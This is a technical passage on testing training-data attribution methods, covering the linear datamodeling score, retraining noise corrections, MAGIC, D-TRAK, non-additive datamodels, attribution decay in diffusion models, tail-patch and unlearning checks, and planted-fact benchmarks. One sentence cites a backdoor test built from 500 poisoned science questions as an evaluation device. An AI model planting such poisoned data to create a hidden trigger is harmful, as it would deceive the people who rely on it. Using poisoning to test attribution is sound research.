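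Let τᵢ(q) be the score of training example i for query q, and let S₁, …, Sₘ be random subsets of equal size. The predicted output for a subset is the sum of its members' scores:

g(q, Sⱼ) = Σ τᵢ(q), summed over the examples i in Sⱼ

The tester trains a model on each subset, with parameters θ(Sⱼ), and measures the behaviour f on the query. The LDS is the Spearman correlation ρ, which compares only the order of the values:

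LDS(q) = ρ( [f(q, θ(S₁)), …, f(q, θ(Sₘ))], [g(q, S₁), …, g(q, Sₘ)] )

Suppose there are four training examples, with scores 3, 1, 0 and −1, and the tester retrains on four subsets of two.

| Subset | Predicted sum | Rank | Retrained output | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| {1, 3} | 3 + 0 = 3 | 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 0 |
| {2, 4} | 1 − 1 = 0 | 3 | 0.2 | 4 | −1 |
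| {3, 4} | 0 − 1 = −1 | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 1 |

With no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where d is the difference in rank and m is the number of subsets. Here Σd² = 2 and m = 4, so the LDS is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The scores rank the two best subsets correctly and swap the other two.

Doubling every score and adding 5 gives 11, 7, 5 and 3. The predicted sums become 18, 16, 10 and 8. Their order is the same, so the LDS is still 0.8, although example 4 is now scored as helpful instead of harmful. Because all subsets have the same size, adding a constant to every score shifts every sum equally. The LDS therefore doesn't test whether the scores have the right size, or whether their signs correctly separate helpful from harmful examples. Someone who wants to delete every example with a negative score needs to check the signs separately.

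Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each with half the training data, and trained five models on each. They averaged the five models' outputs to reduce retraining noise, computed the LDS for each of 2,000 queries, and reported the mean. The same 500 models can be reused for every query and method, whereas a top-removal test needs new training runs for each combination of query and method. This is one practical reason the LDS is popular. However, *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that estimates of the LDS still take a lot of compute and can be biased.

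A high LDS also leaves individual scores uncertain. With 50,000 training images and 100 subsets, the test compares 100 sums of 25,000 scores each, and many different sets of scores would give similar sums. Park and colleagues compared TRAK's scores directly with those of datamodels on CIFAR-10, counting only the training images to which the datamodel gave some weight. The rank correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.03 for influence functions. TRAK and datamodels therefore still disagree a great deal about which images matter, although both predict retraining comparatively well.

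### How current methods score

The next table gives LDS results for subsets containing half the training data. The FashionMNIST results come from Bae, Lin and colleagues, who used a small network and about a tenth of the dataset. The others come from Park and colleagues, who trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on the much larger ImageNet, and fine-tuned BERT on QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question.

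| Method | FashionMNIST, scores from one model | FashionMNIST, scores from ten models | CIFAR-10 | QNLI | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.03 | 0.04 | – | – | – |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Influence functions, earlier approximation | – | – | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
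| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 | – | – | – |
| Datamodels | – | – | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

Averaging scores over several trained models raises TRAK's LDS on FashionMNIST from 0.08 to 0.26, but makes hardly any difference for TracIn. A comparison between TRAK and another method therefore means little unless it includes how many models each method used. TRAK used 20 models in the CIFAR-10 column.

Datamodels score below TRAK, even though researchers fit them to the quantity that the LDS measures, because these were fitted using too few training runs. The CIFAR-10 datamodel in the table estimated 50,000 coefficients from only 5,000 trained models. It still took 2,500 minutes of computation, compared with 20 minutes for TRAK. With enough runs, datamodels do better than TRAK. Park and colleagues therefore describe them as a kind of oracle that usually takes too much computation to use.

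Most of these scores are low in absolute terms. An LDS of 0.27 is a rank correlation, and it means the predicted ranks account for about 7% of the variation in the actual ranks. Some of the rest comes from retraining noise, which lowers every method's score, rather than from the method's error.

The ranking of the methods can also depend on how the model is trained. Bae, Lin and colleagues trained networks for only three epochs (passes through the data) on datasets with 30% of the labels or target values corrupted. SOURCE still ranked first, but influence functions did worse than TracIn, which they had beaten on well-trained networks. SOURCE also did well when the researchers trained a network on one dataset and then another, and asked how the first had affected the final model. Influence functions and TRAK cannot separate the two stages.

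Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, report much higher scores. When they removed a random 1% of the training data, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing.

These results are not directly comparable with the table, because Ilyas and Engstrom changed the test in two ways. They removed 1% of the data instead of half, which suits an estimate based on a derivative. MAGIC's own score fell somewhat when they removed 20%. They also kept the initial parameters and the order of the data the same in every retraining run. They justify this by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction f̂ into two parts:

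E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

The average is over the randomness of training. The last term is the variation between runs on the same data, which no attribution method can trace to the data. Fixing the randomness makes that term zero, so a perfect score becomes possible.

Fixing the randomness also changes the reference from what training produces on average to what this particular run would have produced with different data. This puts TRAK and EK-FAC at a disadvantage because they don't follow the run's individual steps, whereas MAGIC differentiates through that exact run. The single-run reference is arguably the right one for explaining an existing model. A company that will retrain from scratch cares more about the average, which MAGIC can also estimate when repeated over several seeds.

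Even with these qualifications, the gap is too large to dismiss. MAGIC also predicted the actual size of the change in loss, which the LDS doesn't require, while TRAK and EK-FAC gave values of the wrong order of magnitude. The main obstacles to using MAGIC are practical. It needs a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, so the procedure sometimes has to be altered. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and attribute only what follows, but this ignores the influence of the earliest data. Each query also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A single CIFAR-10 query takes about 15 minutes on one processor, which is less than TRAK or EK-FAC needs, but MAGIC's total time grows with every further query while theirs stays nearly constant.

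Quirke and colleagues repeated the comparison in their own software. They closely followed Ilyas and Engstrom's settings, fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model, on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and used 50 queries and 400 retrained models. MAGIC scored 0.983, SOURCE 0.387, EK-FAC 0.257 and TrackStar 0.184. A second group thus obtained nearly the same result for MAGIC with a separate implementation. The order also fits their advice on choosing a method. TrackStar's strength is compressing gradients to handle very large datasets, and it came last in a setting that makes little use of this.

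### Why LDS and top-removal tests can disagree

Bae, Lin and colleagues found that SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task except ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 when they averaged scores over ten models. On that task, SOURCE was still the best at finding the training images whose removal flips a prediction.

A constructed case shows how this can happen. Suppose that one training example raises the model's output by 10, 500 others raise it by 1 each, and 500 more lower it by 1 each, and that these effects are additive. Method A finds the example with the largest effect and gives all the others a score of zero. Method B scores the other 1,000 correctly but gives that example zero.

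When each subset is a random half of the data, each example appears in about half the subsets, so its contribution to the variation between them is proportional to its squared effect. The big example contributes 100 and the small ones contribute 1,000 in total. Method A therefore has an LDS of about 0.3 and method B about 0.95. But removing only the top-ranked example lowers the output by 10 for method A and by 1 for method B. Removing the top 50 lowers it by about 10 for method A, because its other 49 choices are arbitrary, and by 50 for method B.

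The LDS thus depends mostly on how well a method handles the bulk of the training data, while a top-removal test depends on the k examples the method ranks highest. The choice of k can decide which method wins, as it did for Euclidean distance on SST-2. The usual LDS also removes half of the training data, while a top-removal test may remove less than 1%.

Theory gives some reason to expect such a split for TRAK. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses the method's approximations one by one. Treating the network as linear introduces a substantial error, but highly influential examples can still be told apart from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients too far can remove that distinction. TRAK may therefore be good at finding the most influential examples even though its scores are inaccurate overall. However, the formal results cover models with fewer parameters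 than training examples, and most modern networks have more.

Someone who wants to show a user the few examples behind a prediction should therefore give more weight to top removal, with k close to the number shown. The LDS is more relevant for choosing among many possible training sets. The company in the earlier example would remove everything from one supplier, which is neither a random sample nor the top of a ranking. Its best test would be to remove the documents of a few other suppliers, one supplier at a time, and check whether the summed scores predict the results.

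### D-TRAK: a higher score with less theory

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. During training, the model receives an image with added noise and predicts that noise. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the added noise. The theory behind TRAK implies that one should use the gradient of this loss to explain it.

In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) tried replacing the loss with other quantities. Their method, D-TRAK, uses the squared size of the predicted noise, which doesn't involve the correct answer. They knew of no theoretical justification for this, but it gave a much higher LDS than the loss did on models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and on a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that they had fine-tuned on artworks.

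The reference values for the LDS come from models that the researchers retrained, so a method can't match them consistently without containing some information about the effects of the data. A win by a method without a justification is therefore not enough reason to distrust the score. D-TRAK also did better in a different retraining test, in which Zheng and colleagues removed the top-ranked training images, retrained, and compared the newly generated images with the originals.

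A more serious concern is that researchers who try many variants and keep the one with the highest LDS will tend to overestimate how well it works, unless they measure it again on new queries and newly trained models. This applies to TRAK as well as D-TRAK. Park and colleagues set TRAK's threshold for turning small scores into zeros by choosing the value with the highest LDS in cross-validation. Such selection is unlikely to explain a large gain that appears on several datasets, but it is a reason to keep some retrained models aside for the final comparison.

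The result counts against the theory as applied to these models. If TRAK's linear approximation fails, the gradient that the theory recommends may not be the best predictor. Zheng and colleagues similarly conclude that theoretical assumptions can lead to worse attribution in non-convex settings.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) argue instead, in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, that the earlier methods applied the theory to the wrong quantity. The diffusion loss compares a model's output with the true noise, so the difference between two models' losses compares their outputs only indirectly. The output can change while the loss stays the same, as in the example with training values 2, 4 and 9. Lin and colleagues therefore measure the distance between the outputs of the models with and without a training image, and derive an attribution score from it. Their method has a theoretical derivation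 and reached a higher LDS than D-TRAK.

On this account, the problem was the choice of behaviour, and theory becomes useful again once a better behaviour is chosen. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that TracIn worked much better for classifiers with the logit than with the loss. But it doesn't fully explain D-TRAK. Zheng and colleagues used the ordinary diffusion loss as the behaviour in their LDS tests, so D-TRAK predicted changes in the loss better than the loss's own gradient did.

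D-TRAK may do better because its gradients are less noisy. Both gradients multiply the sensitivity of the model's output to its parameters by another factor. For the loss, that factor is the model's remaining error, which in a well-trained model is small and depends heavily on the noise drawn, while for D-TRAK it is the output itself, which is larger and steadier. One could test this explanation by averaging the loss gradient over many more noise draws and checking whether the gap closes.

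## Noise, interactions and cheaper substitutes in retraining tests

A low LDS can mean that the attribution method is poor or that the test is imprecise. Vary and colleagues identify three sources of error. Retraining on the same subset with a new seed gives a different output. The attribution scores also vary, for instance with the trained model used to compute them. Finally, the tester estimates a correlation from a limited number of subsets.

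### Correcting the LDS

Suppose a tester trains R models on each subset and averages their outputs. Let λ be the variance of the retraining noise divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. The noise has nothing to do with the attribution scores, so it leaves their covariance with the outputs unchanged, but it makes the outputs vary more. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, so it shrinks:

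observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the median λ over queries is 3.43, so the noise variance is more than three times the signal variance. With the usual five models per subset, the divisor is √(1 + 3.43/5) ≈ 1.30, and a true correlation of 0.50 appears as about 0.39. Even 20 models per subset would only raise the observed correlation to 0.46. For BERT on QNLI, the median λ is 0.19, and the same true correlation would appear as 0.49 with five models. The noise is probably lower for BERT because every fine-tuning run starts from the same pretrained weights.

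For a given query, the divisor is the same for every attribution method, so this error rarely changes which method scores highest, but it distorts comparisons between tasks. In the earlier table, TRAK scored 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.42 on QNLI. Multiplying by the divisors gives roughly 0.35 and 0.43, so retraining noise may explain about half of the gap.

The correction needs at least two models per subset, because the spread between models trained on the same subset is used to estimate the noise variance. The tester divides this estimate by R, the number of models per subset, and subtracts the result from the variance of the averaged outputs. This gives an estimate of the signal variance to use in the correlation. For example, if the signal variance is 1 and the noise variance is 3.43, averages of two models have a variance of about 2.7, and subtracting half of 3.43 recovers the 1.

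The correction changes how a tester should divide a fixed number of retrainings. Without it, training more models per subset reduces the noise but leaves fewer subsets. In Vary and colleagues' analysis, the bound on the error falls with the cube root of the number of retrainings, so halving the bound takes eight times as many. With the correction, the bound falls with the square root, and halving it takes four times as many. At CIFAR-10 noise levels, the correction with two models per subset was less biased than plain averaging over 20. Testers who only want to reproduce the standard five-model LDS, including its noise, can do so with 2 to 5 times fewer retrainings.

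The formula holds for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, while the LDS uses ranks. Vary and colleagues convert between the two by assuming that predicted and actual outputs follow a joint normal distribution. This assumption is not exactly true, especially for GPT-2 on WikiText, but the average error it caused across 220 settings stayed below 0.006.

Noise in the attribution scores follows the same pattern. If c is its variance relative to the signal, averaging scores over E models gives a correlation proportional to 1/√(1 + c/E). Vary and colleagues estimate c from the disagreement between a few sets of scores and use it to forecast the LDS of a larger ensemble. Two sets were usually enough to come within 0.008 of the measured value, though TRAK with one model per set needed five. Under this formula, averaging over ten models can multiply the correlation by at most √10, or about 3.2. TRAK's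 rise from 0.08 to 0.26 on FashionMNIST is about that large, so its scores from a single model must have been mostly noise.

The error from using too few subsets is partly a bias. With M subsets, the rank correlation ρ comes out too close to zero on average, because it mixes in some of Kendall's τ, which is usually smaller. An unbiased estimate is

((M + 1)ρ − 3τ) / (M − 2)

In the earlier example with four subsets, ρ is 0.8 and τ is 0.67, so the corrected value is exactly 1, even though the scores put two subsets in the wrong order. The correction is right only on average, and four subsets give very little information about a single query. But testers usually average over many queries, which removes much of the random error but none of the bias. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 queries, 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as 96 without it, and four subsets gave a relative error of 3.2%. Those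 four subsets still took 160 training runs, because Vary and colleagues trained 40 models on each.

### When effects do not add up

A more precise LDS still tests a sum of scores. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, give an example in which no sum can be right. A model answers a query correctly if its training data contains at least one of examples 1 and 2, and at least one of examples 3 and 4. Examples 1 and 2 might state the same fact, and examples 3 and 4 a second fact that the answer also requires. Writing zᵢ = 1 if example i is present and 0 if it is absent, the output is

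v = (z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂)(z₃ + z₄ − z₃z₄)

Removing any single example changes nothing, so all four leave-one-out effects are zero, but removing examples 1 and 2 together destroys the behaviour. The table compares the actual output with two additive predictions. One adds up the exact leave-one-out effects, and the other comes from the linear regression that best fits all 16 subsets, which gives each example a score of 0.375.

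| Examples removed | Actual output | Prediction from leave-one-out effects | Prediction from the best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.56 |

The linear fit at least shows that the examples matter, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.76 with the actual outputs over the 16 subsets. But it predicts the same output whether examples 1 and 3 or examples 1 and 2 are removed, although the first removal is harmless and the second destroys the prediction. If all subsets had the same size, as in the LDS, the four equal scores would add up to the same sum for every subset, so the fit couldn't predict any differences between them.

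The opposite error occurs when examples have an effect only in combination. If the output for the query requires all four, removing any one of them lowers it from 1 to 0. The four leave-one-out effects then add up to −4, although the output can't fall by more than 1.

Heidari and colleagues prove that the limitation applies to any method that adds up fixed scores, whether they come from influence functions, TracIn, TRAK or any other source. Better gradients or a better Hessian can't remove it, but recomputing the scores after each removal can, because once example 1 is gone, example 2 has a leave-one-out effect of −1.

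A retraining test is more likely to expose interactions between training examples when it removes more data. Suppose two documents contain the same fact. Removing a random half of the data deletes both about a quarter of the time, while removing a random 1% deletes both about once in 10,000 trials. MAGIC's LDS of 0.96 came from 1% removals, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a company deletes every document from one supplier, which may remove every copy of a fact.

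To represent such dependencies, Heidari and colleagues fit a predictor that multiplies as well as adds:

v̂ = Σᵣ Πⱼ (αᵣⱼ + βᵣⱼ zⱼ)

Each product has one factor for every group of training examples, so it can represent an effect that depends on many groups at once. Using few products keeps the predictor compact, and four are enough for the example above. This version is called TNDM-CP. A second version, TNDM-TT, links the groups in a chain of small matrices and works best when related groups are next to each other in the chain.

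They tested these predictors on small transformers that performed a sequence of additions, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. The training data had 24 removable groups, and several groups taught the same step. They trained a separate transformer on each random subset of groups, fitted the predictors to the results, and predicted the log-probability of the correct answer for held-out subsets. In the table, a prediction error of 0 is perfect, and 1 is about the error from always guessing the average. The last column gives the error in predicting the effect of removing all groups that teach one step.

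| Predictor | Prediction error, 512 subsets | Prediction error, 1,024 subsets | Joint-removal error, 1,024 subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.741 |
| Linear plus pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.125 |
| Selected terms of up to three groups | 0.635 | 0.271 | 6.292 |
| Kernel regression | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.100 |
| TNDM-CP | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.939 |
| TNDM-TT | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.395 |

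Doubling the data barely helped the linear predictor, so its problem is its form, not a lack of retraining runs. The predictor in the third row did better on random subsets than the one with pairs, but its error on joint removals was almost three times as large. Accuracy on random subsets, which the LDS measures, therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on the removals a user cares about.

Heidari and colleagues designed this task to contain strong interactions, and their results on more ordinary fine-tuning were less dramatic. For Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned on associations between facts about sport and music, the linear predictor explained 58% of the variance on held-out subsets and a single TNDM-CP explained 67%. Adding pairs to the linear predictor didn't help. On AG News, a news classification task, the best predictor varied with the number of subsets, and simpler ones often did best. Additive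 scores seem to be a reasonable approximation for some tasks but a poor one where the data contains substitutes or parts that only work together. The nonlinear predictors also needed hundreds of retraining runs for just 24 groups, so they are better suited to questions about a few suppliers than about 50,000 images.

### Attribution decay

Redundancy may be normal in large datasets. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*), Dai and Gifford (2026) measured how much a generated image changes when one unit of training data is missing. A unit was a single image, all images of one person, or all works by one artist.

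Retraining without each unit of data would have taken far too much computation, so one study used generators from which data could be removed after training. Each generator is an ensemble of diffusion models whose outputs are averaged at every step, and each component trains on a different part of the data. To remove an artist, the study drops every component trained on the artist's work and generates the image again from the same random noise. Each unit is assigned to a different combination of components, all of the same size, so dropping one unit's components always leaves at least one component trained on any other unit. The number of components needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of units. In principle, 20 components allow 184,756 different combinations of ten.

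The counterfactual radius of a generated image is the largest change that removing any one unit of training data can cause. Across 24 ensembles trained on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven datasets, the average radius fell as the training set grew, roughly as a power law. This pattern is called attribution decay. The power law fit differences between pixels better (R² of 0.85) than differences in content as measured by the image model OpenCLIP (0.59). The radius also fell with training set size when the units were people or artists.

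With this method, dropping components can change the image even if the missing data was irrelevant. To check their result, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on handwritten digits, one for each possible removal from a set of 256 and from a set of 1,024, plus one on each full set. The radius was again smaller for the larger set. Because one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset, they also divided the digits into 96 units, so that each removal took out about the same proportion. The radius still fell as the training set grew from 256 to 8,192 images.

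Even when the radius is small, some change is unavoidable for images with continuous pixel values. With digits in pure black and white, however, 14 of 3,731 generated images (under half a percent) stayed identical whichever unit was missing. This shows that such images exist, but not that they are common.

Dai and Gifford then tested attribution by similarity. For one output of a generator trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest training image was *View of Castel Gandolfo* by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the output largely unchanged. To estimate how often this happens, they counted how many outputs would still have the same nearest training image after that image was removed, and divided by the equivalent figure for removing a random unit. This ratio, the false attribution rate, rose with the size of the training set.

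Dai and Gifford conjecture that large datasets contain the important features many times over, so other data fills in for whatever is missing, as in examples 1 and 2 above but on a larger scale. Their conclusion that attribution to a single image, person or artist is practically impossible for today's commercial generators goes further than their experiments. These stop at 162,770 images, while some commercial models train on about a billion. The conclusion also has exceptions at that scale. In earlier work they cite, a production model generated near-copies of training images about once in a million outputs. They don't rule out attribution to larger groups of data.

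If the true effect of each individual example is close to zero, a faithful method should return scores close to zero, in units that the user can compare with the behaviour, such as a change in probability. Most methods instead produce a ranking, so some image always comes first and may look like the source of the output even if removing it would change nothing. Cosine similarities make this worse because they discard the size of the gradients. Rank-based tests such as the LDS can't detect the problem because they ignore the size of the scores.

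A method's report should compare the largest estimated effect with the variation between training runs. If the effect is smaller than that variation, the useful answer is that no single example made a measurable difference, and the report could also include the effect of a larger group.

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, report a possible parallel in language models. They looked for the fine-tuning data behind various behaviours of OLMo models, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid, then filtered it out and retrained. Most behaviours hardly changed. They tried language models as raters, probes, and gradient methods including EK-FAC, and none beat random removal on most behaviours. This could mean that the methods failed, or that no modest part of the fine-tuning data was responsible. Testers can't tell which from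 a tie with random removal unless they know of some removal that changes the behaviour.

### One more training step in place of retraining

Almost no one can retrain a model with 70 billion parameters on a hundred subsets. The tail-patch score, which comes from the work that introduced TrackStar, avoids this retraining. The tester trains the finished model for one more step on the examples that a method ranks highest for a query, then measures how much the probability of the query's text rises.

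Li, Le and colleagues (2026) used this score in *LoRIF* to evaluate an influence method that compresses stored gradients. They trained on all the top examples as one batch, whereas the original version takes a separate step for each example and averages the results. They used eight examples for OLMo-3-7B and 48 for Apertus-70B, and tuned the learning rate by hand so that the step had a visible effect without breaking the model.

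Li, Le and colleagues justified substituting the tail-patch score for the LDS by computing both on GPT-2 small, where retraining is feasible. Across methods and settings, the tail-patch score rose roughly in line with the LDS. Representation similarity departed most from this trend. They suspect this is because it doesn't use gradients, so it doesn't select for examples that would change the parameters most in a training step.

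That exception limits what the agreement can support. Most of the other methods in the comparison are gradient methods that differ in how much they compress and how they correct for curvature, so the test is best established for choosing among close relatives. On OLMo-3-7B, the score was 0.99% for the best LoRIF setting, 0.55% for LoGRA, an earlier method that stores less compressed gradients, and 0.14% for representation similarity. The first difference is good evidence that LoRIF improves on LoGRA by this measure. The low score for representation similarity is harder to interpret, because the test may simply not suit it. (Its LDS on GPT-2 small was also close to zero, at 0.01, so it does badly by either standard there.)

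Using the tail-patch score assumes that the effect of seeing an example again, at the end of training, indicates what the example contributed the first time. The score therefore measures something close to the effect of one gradient step, which gradient similarity estimates, and not the leave-one-out effect. The two effects differ when training data is redundant. Another step on example 1 may well strengthen the model's answer, even though the model would have learned the answer without it. Like a top-removal test, the score also checks only the top of the ranking.

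Li, Le and colleagues also ran a small retraining test. They removed 50 randomly chosen examples, one at a time, from a set of 1,024, and measured each effect over 50 pairs of training runs with matching seeds. LoRIF's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with these effects, against 0.36 for LoGRA. LoRIF also did better than LoGRA in the tail-patch test, by a much larger margin. The retraining test also shows that leave-one-out effects can be measured on a neural network if the dataset is small and the tester can do about 2,500 training runs.

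### Unlearning as a causal check

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, used it to check where OLMo3-7B's abilities come from. They used TrackStar to score 5.7 million documents sampled from the model's 1.26 billion distinct training documents, and sorted them by 24 topics and 24 formats. The topics with positive influence on SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, included literature and social life. These topics had negative influence on three tests of science and academic knowledge.

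For each topic, they then made the model unlearn the documents with the highest scores for a given benchmark and, separately, a random set of documents from the same topic. To do this, they trained a small add-on to the model's weights with an objective that balances forgetting the chosen text against keeping general ability. The result is the difference in lost accuracy between the two sets.

Drawing the random baseline from within the topic is the strongest part of this design, because a method then gets no credit for merely finding the right category. The same-class baseline that Bae, Lin and colleagues used for top removal has the same effect.

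By this standard, the scores clearly passed on one of four benchmarks, SocialIQA, which tests social reasoning. Unlearning the top-ranked documents did significantly more damage there than the baseline. On MMLU STEM, which tests science and mathematics knowledge, the difference was significant in one statistical test but not in another. On MMLU Social Sciences it was not significant, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, unlearning the top-ranked documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones. Matlin and colleagues describe these results as partial validation, which is generous because only the SocialIQA result clearly supports the scores.

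A null result could mean that TrackStar's scores are wrong, that the unlearning was incomplete, or that the two steps don't match. The benchmark gradients came from the instruction-tuned version of the model, while the unlearning used the base model.

A positive result also needs care, because the test relies on the assumption that unlearning a document has the same effect as never having trained on it. The main comparison used the 200 top-ranked documents per topic. Retraining from scratch without 200 of 1.26 billion documents would almost certainly leave SocialIQA accuracy unchanged, because the model would learn the same things from other documents. Unlearning instead pushes the model away from the content of those 200 documents, which overlaps with the content of many others. It may also favour gradient methods, since it moves the parameters against the gradients that those methods used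 to select the documents. The SocialIQA result is therefore evidence about the kind of text that social reasoning draws on, but much weaker evidence that those particular documents were necessary.

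## Tests with planted answers

In a planted-answer test, the tester decides in advance which training examples will teach the model something, then checks whether the attribution method finds them. Retraining and unlearning tests instead start from the documents a method selects. Li, Zhao and colleagues' backdoor test, with its 500 poisoned science questions, was a planted-answer test.

In a test with planted answers, the tester puts a fact, rule or trait into a known set of training examples and trains the model. The tester must then confirm that the model learned the content from those examples, either by using invented content that exists nowhere else or by training a second model without the examples and seeing whether it fails on questions about the content. Finally, the tester asks a question that depends on the planted content, uses the attribution method to rank the training data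 for that question, and counts the planted examples near the top.

Two measures summarise the count. If N is the number of planted examples, then

precision at k = (planted examples in the top k) / k

recall at k = (planted examples in the top k) / N

Suppose there are 20 planted documents and the top 10 results contain six of them. Precision at 10 is 0.6 and recall at 10 is 0.3. Recall at 10 cannot exceed 0.5 here, because at most 10 of the 20 planted documents can appear in the top 10. Setting the cutoff k equal to N, the number of planted documents, removes this ceiling and makes the two measures identical. Some researchers instead count a query as a success if at least one planted document appears in the top k, which is a much easier test to pass. If one of 50 planted documents appears in the top 50, ordinary recall is 0.02, while the easier version gives 1.

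These tests can use one trained model for every query and method, so they need far less computation than repeated retraining. But they rely on the assumption that the planted examples, and only those, are the right answer.

### Stating a fact and influencing a model

Early tests on language models traced facts to training examples, a task called fact tracing. Sindlinger and colleagues summarise the results. Akyürek and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on facts it could not already predict, and found that BM25 retrieved the supporting examples better than TracIn or embedding comparison. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that BM25 was also better than their own method, TrackStar, at retrieving texts that entail a fact. Ruis and colleagues (2025) applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and the documents supporting a fact reached the top 500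 in only 30 to 55% of cases.

BM25 trails the gradient methods on the fact task of the later benchmark DATE-LM. These benchmarks differ in their training data, queries and tasks, so comparing them can't show what makes a method fail.

The result of Chang and colleagues counts against gradient methods only if the documents that state a fact are also the ones that influence the model. These can be different documents. A biography may state that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and yet have no measurable effect, because dozens of other articles state it too. A list of Polish scientists that never mentions Curie may still make "Warsaw" a more likely answer. BM25 can find the biography, but it cannot detect the effect of the list.

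The kind of document a method should retrieve depends on the purpose. A reader checking an answer needs a document that states the fact, and it matters little whether the model learned the fact from that document or another, whereas a developer trying to change the answer needs the documents that influence it. The tail-patch score measures something close to influence, so a method can score well on it but be bad at retrieving documents that state a fact.

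Chang et al. and Ruis et al. also used ordinary pretraining data, where nobody had controlled which documents taught the model a given fact. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting documents that state an invented fact. If no other documents state it, the model must have learned it from the planted documents as a group, although this doesn't show how much each one contributed.

### What repetition and distractors do to recall

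Yu, Wang and colleagues (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, 2026) used invented facts to build the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT). They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on many versions of a dataset that differed in one property at a time.

In the first task, Function Bindings, each fact is about a made-up function that returns the same value for every input. The function names are tokens that the model never saw in pretraining. The query asks for the function's output in a sentence format that none of the documents about that function use. In the second task, Routing Rules, the model learns arbitrary rules for sorting objects. For example, a rule might send vehicles to the "Birch" or the "Cedar" queue depending on whether they have stalled. The query describes a new vehicle with a different mix of attributes.

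Yu and colleagues varied N, the number of documents that teach each fact, from 1 to 50. Each document used different wording and examples. In some versions of Function Bindings, they also added one distractor for every fact document. A distractor has exactly the format of the query but describes an irrelevant function. They measured recall at N for eight gradient-based methods, BM25 and representation similarity, and averaged it over three training runs.

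TRAK's recall on Function Bindings fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC's fell less steeply, from 0.70 to 0.45, and every other gradient-based method stayed below 0.35. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero at every N and also lowered EK-FAC's. On Routing Rules, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32. Increasing the number of facts made less difference.

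The measure does not explain the fall in recall, because with 50 facts and no distractors, a random ranking has an expected recall of 0.02 whether each fact has one document or 50. Redundancy alone does not explain it either. Each of 50 documents has a smaller leave-one-out effect than a single document would, so its score should shrink. But documents about other functions should have even smaller effects, so an accurate method would still rank the planted ones first. TRAK's errors must have become larger than the differences in effect between the planted documents and the others.

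BM25 did well throughout, because the function's name or the rule's attribute words appear in both the query and the right documents. Its success is therefore partly an artefact of the wording of CATT's documents, and Yu and colleagues call for future datasets in which overlap between texts is not a reliable shortcut. Still, the result shows that the texts contained enough information to find the right documents. Similarity between final-layer representations did badly in every setting, so the gradient methods did not lose to every simple method.

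The distractor result needs more caution, because distractors may influence the prediction even though they don't contain the answer. By design, the fact documents don't use the query's format, so the distractors are the only fine-tuning texts that do, and the model could learn from them how to complete such a sentence. A high score for a distractor might then be partly correct. One could check this by comparing the probability of the right answer in models trained with and without distractors. Even if the effect is real, a method that ranks nearly all the planted documents below the distractors has missed the only source of the answer.

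### Why averaging over tokens hides the evidence

A gradient method usually scores a document by the gradient of its average loss per token. Yu and colleagues split this score into a contribution τₜ from each of the document's T tokens:

τ(d, q) = (1/T) Σ τₜ(d, q)

Suppose five of a document's 200 tokens carry the planted fact and score 1, while the rest score 0. The document's average score is 5/200 = 0.025, so it ranks below a document that is unrelated to the query but whose tokens all score 0.03. Yu and colleagues call this dilution and address it by averaging only the highest-scoring tokens. With the top ten, the first document scores 0.5 and the second still scores 0.03.

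(A token's score is not the effect of deleting that token, because the network's activations at each position also carry information about the preceding text. It only shows where in the document the gradient signal arises.)

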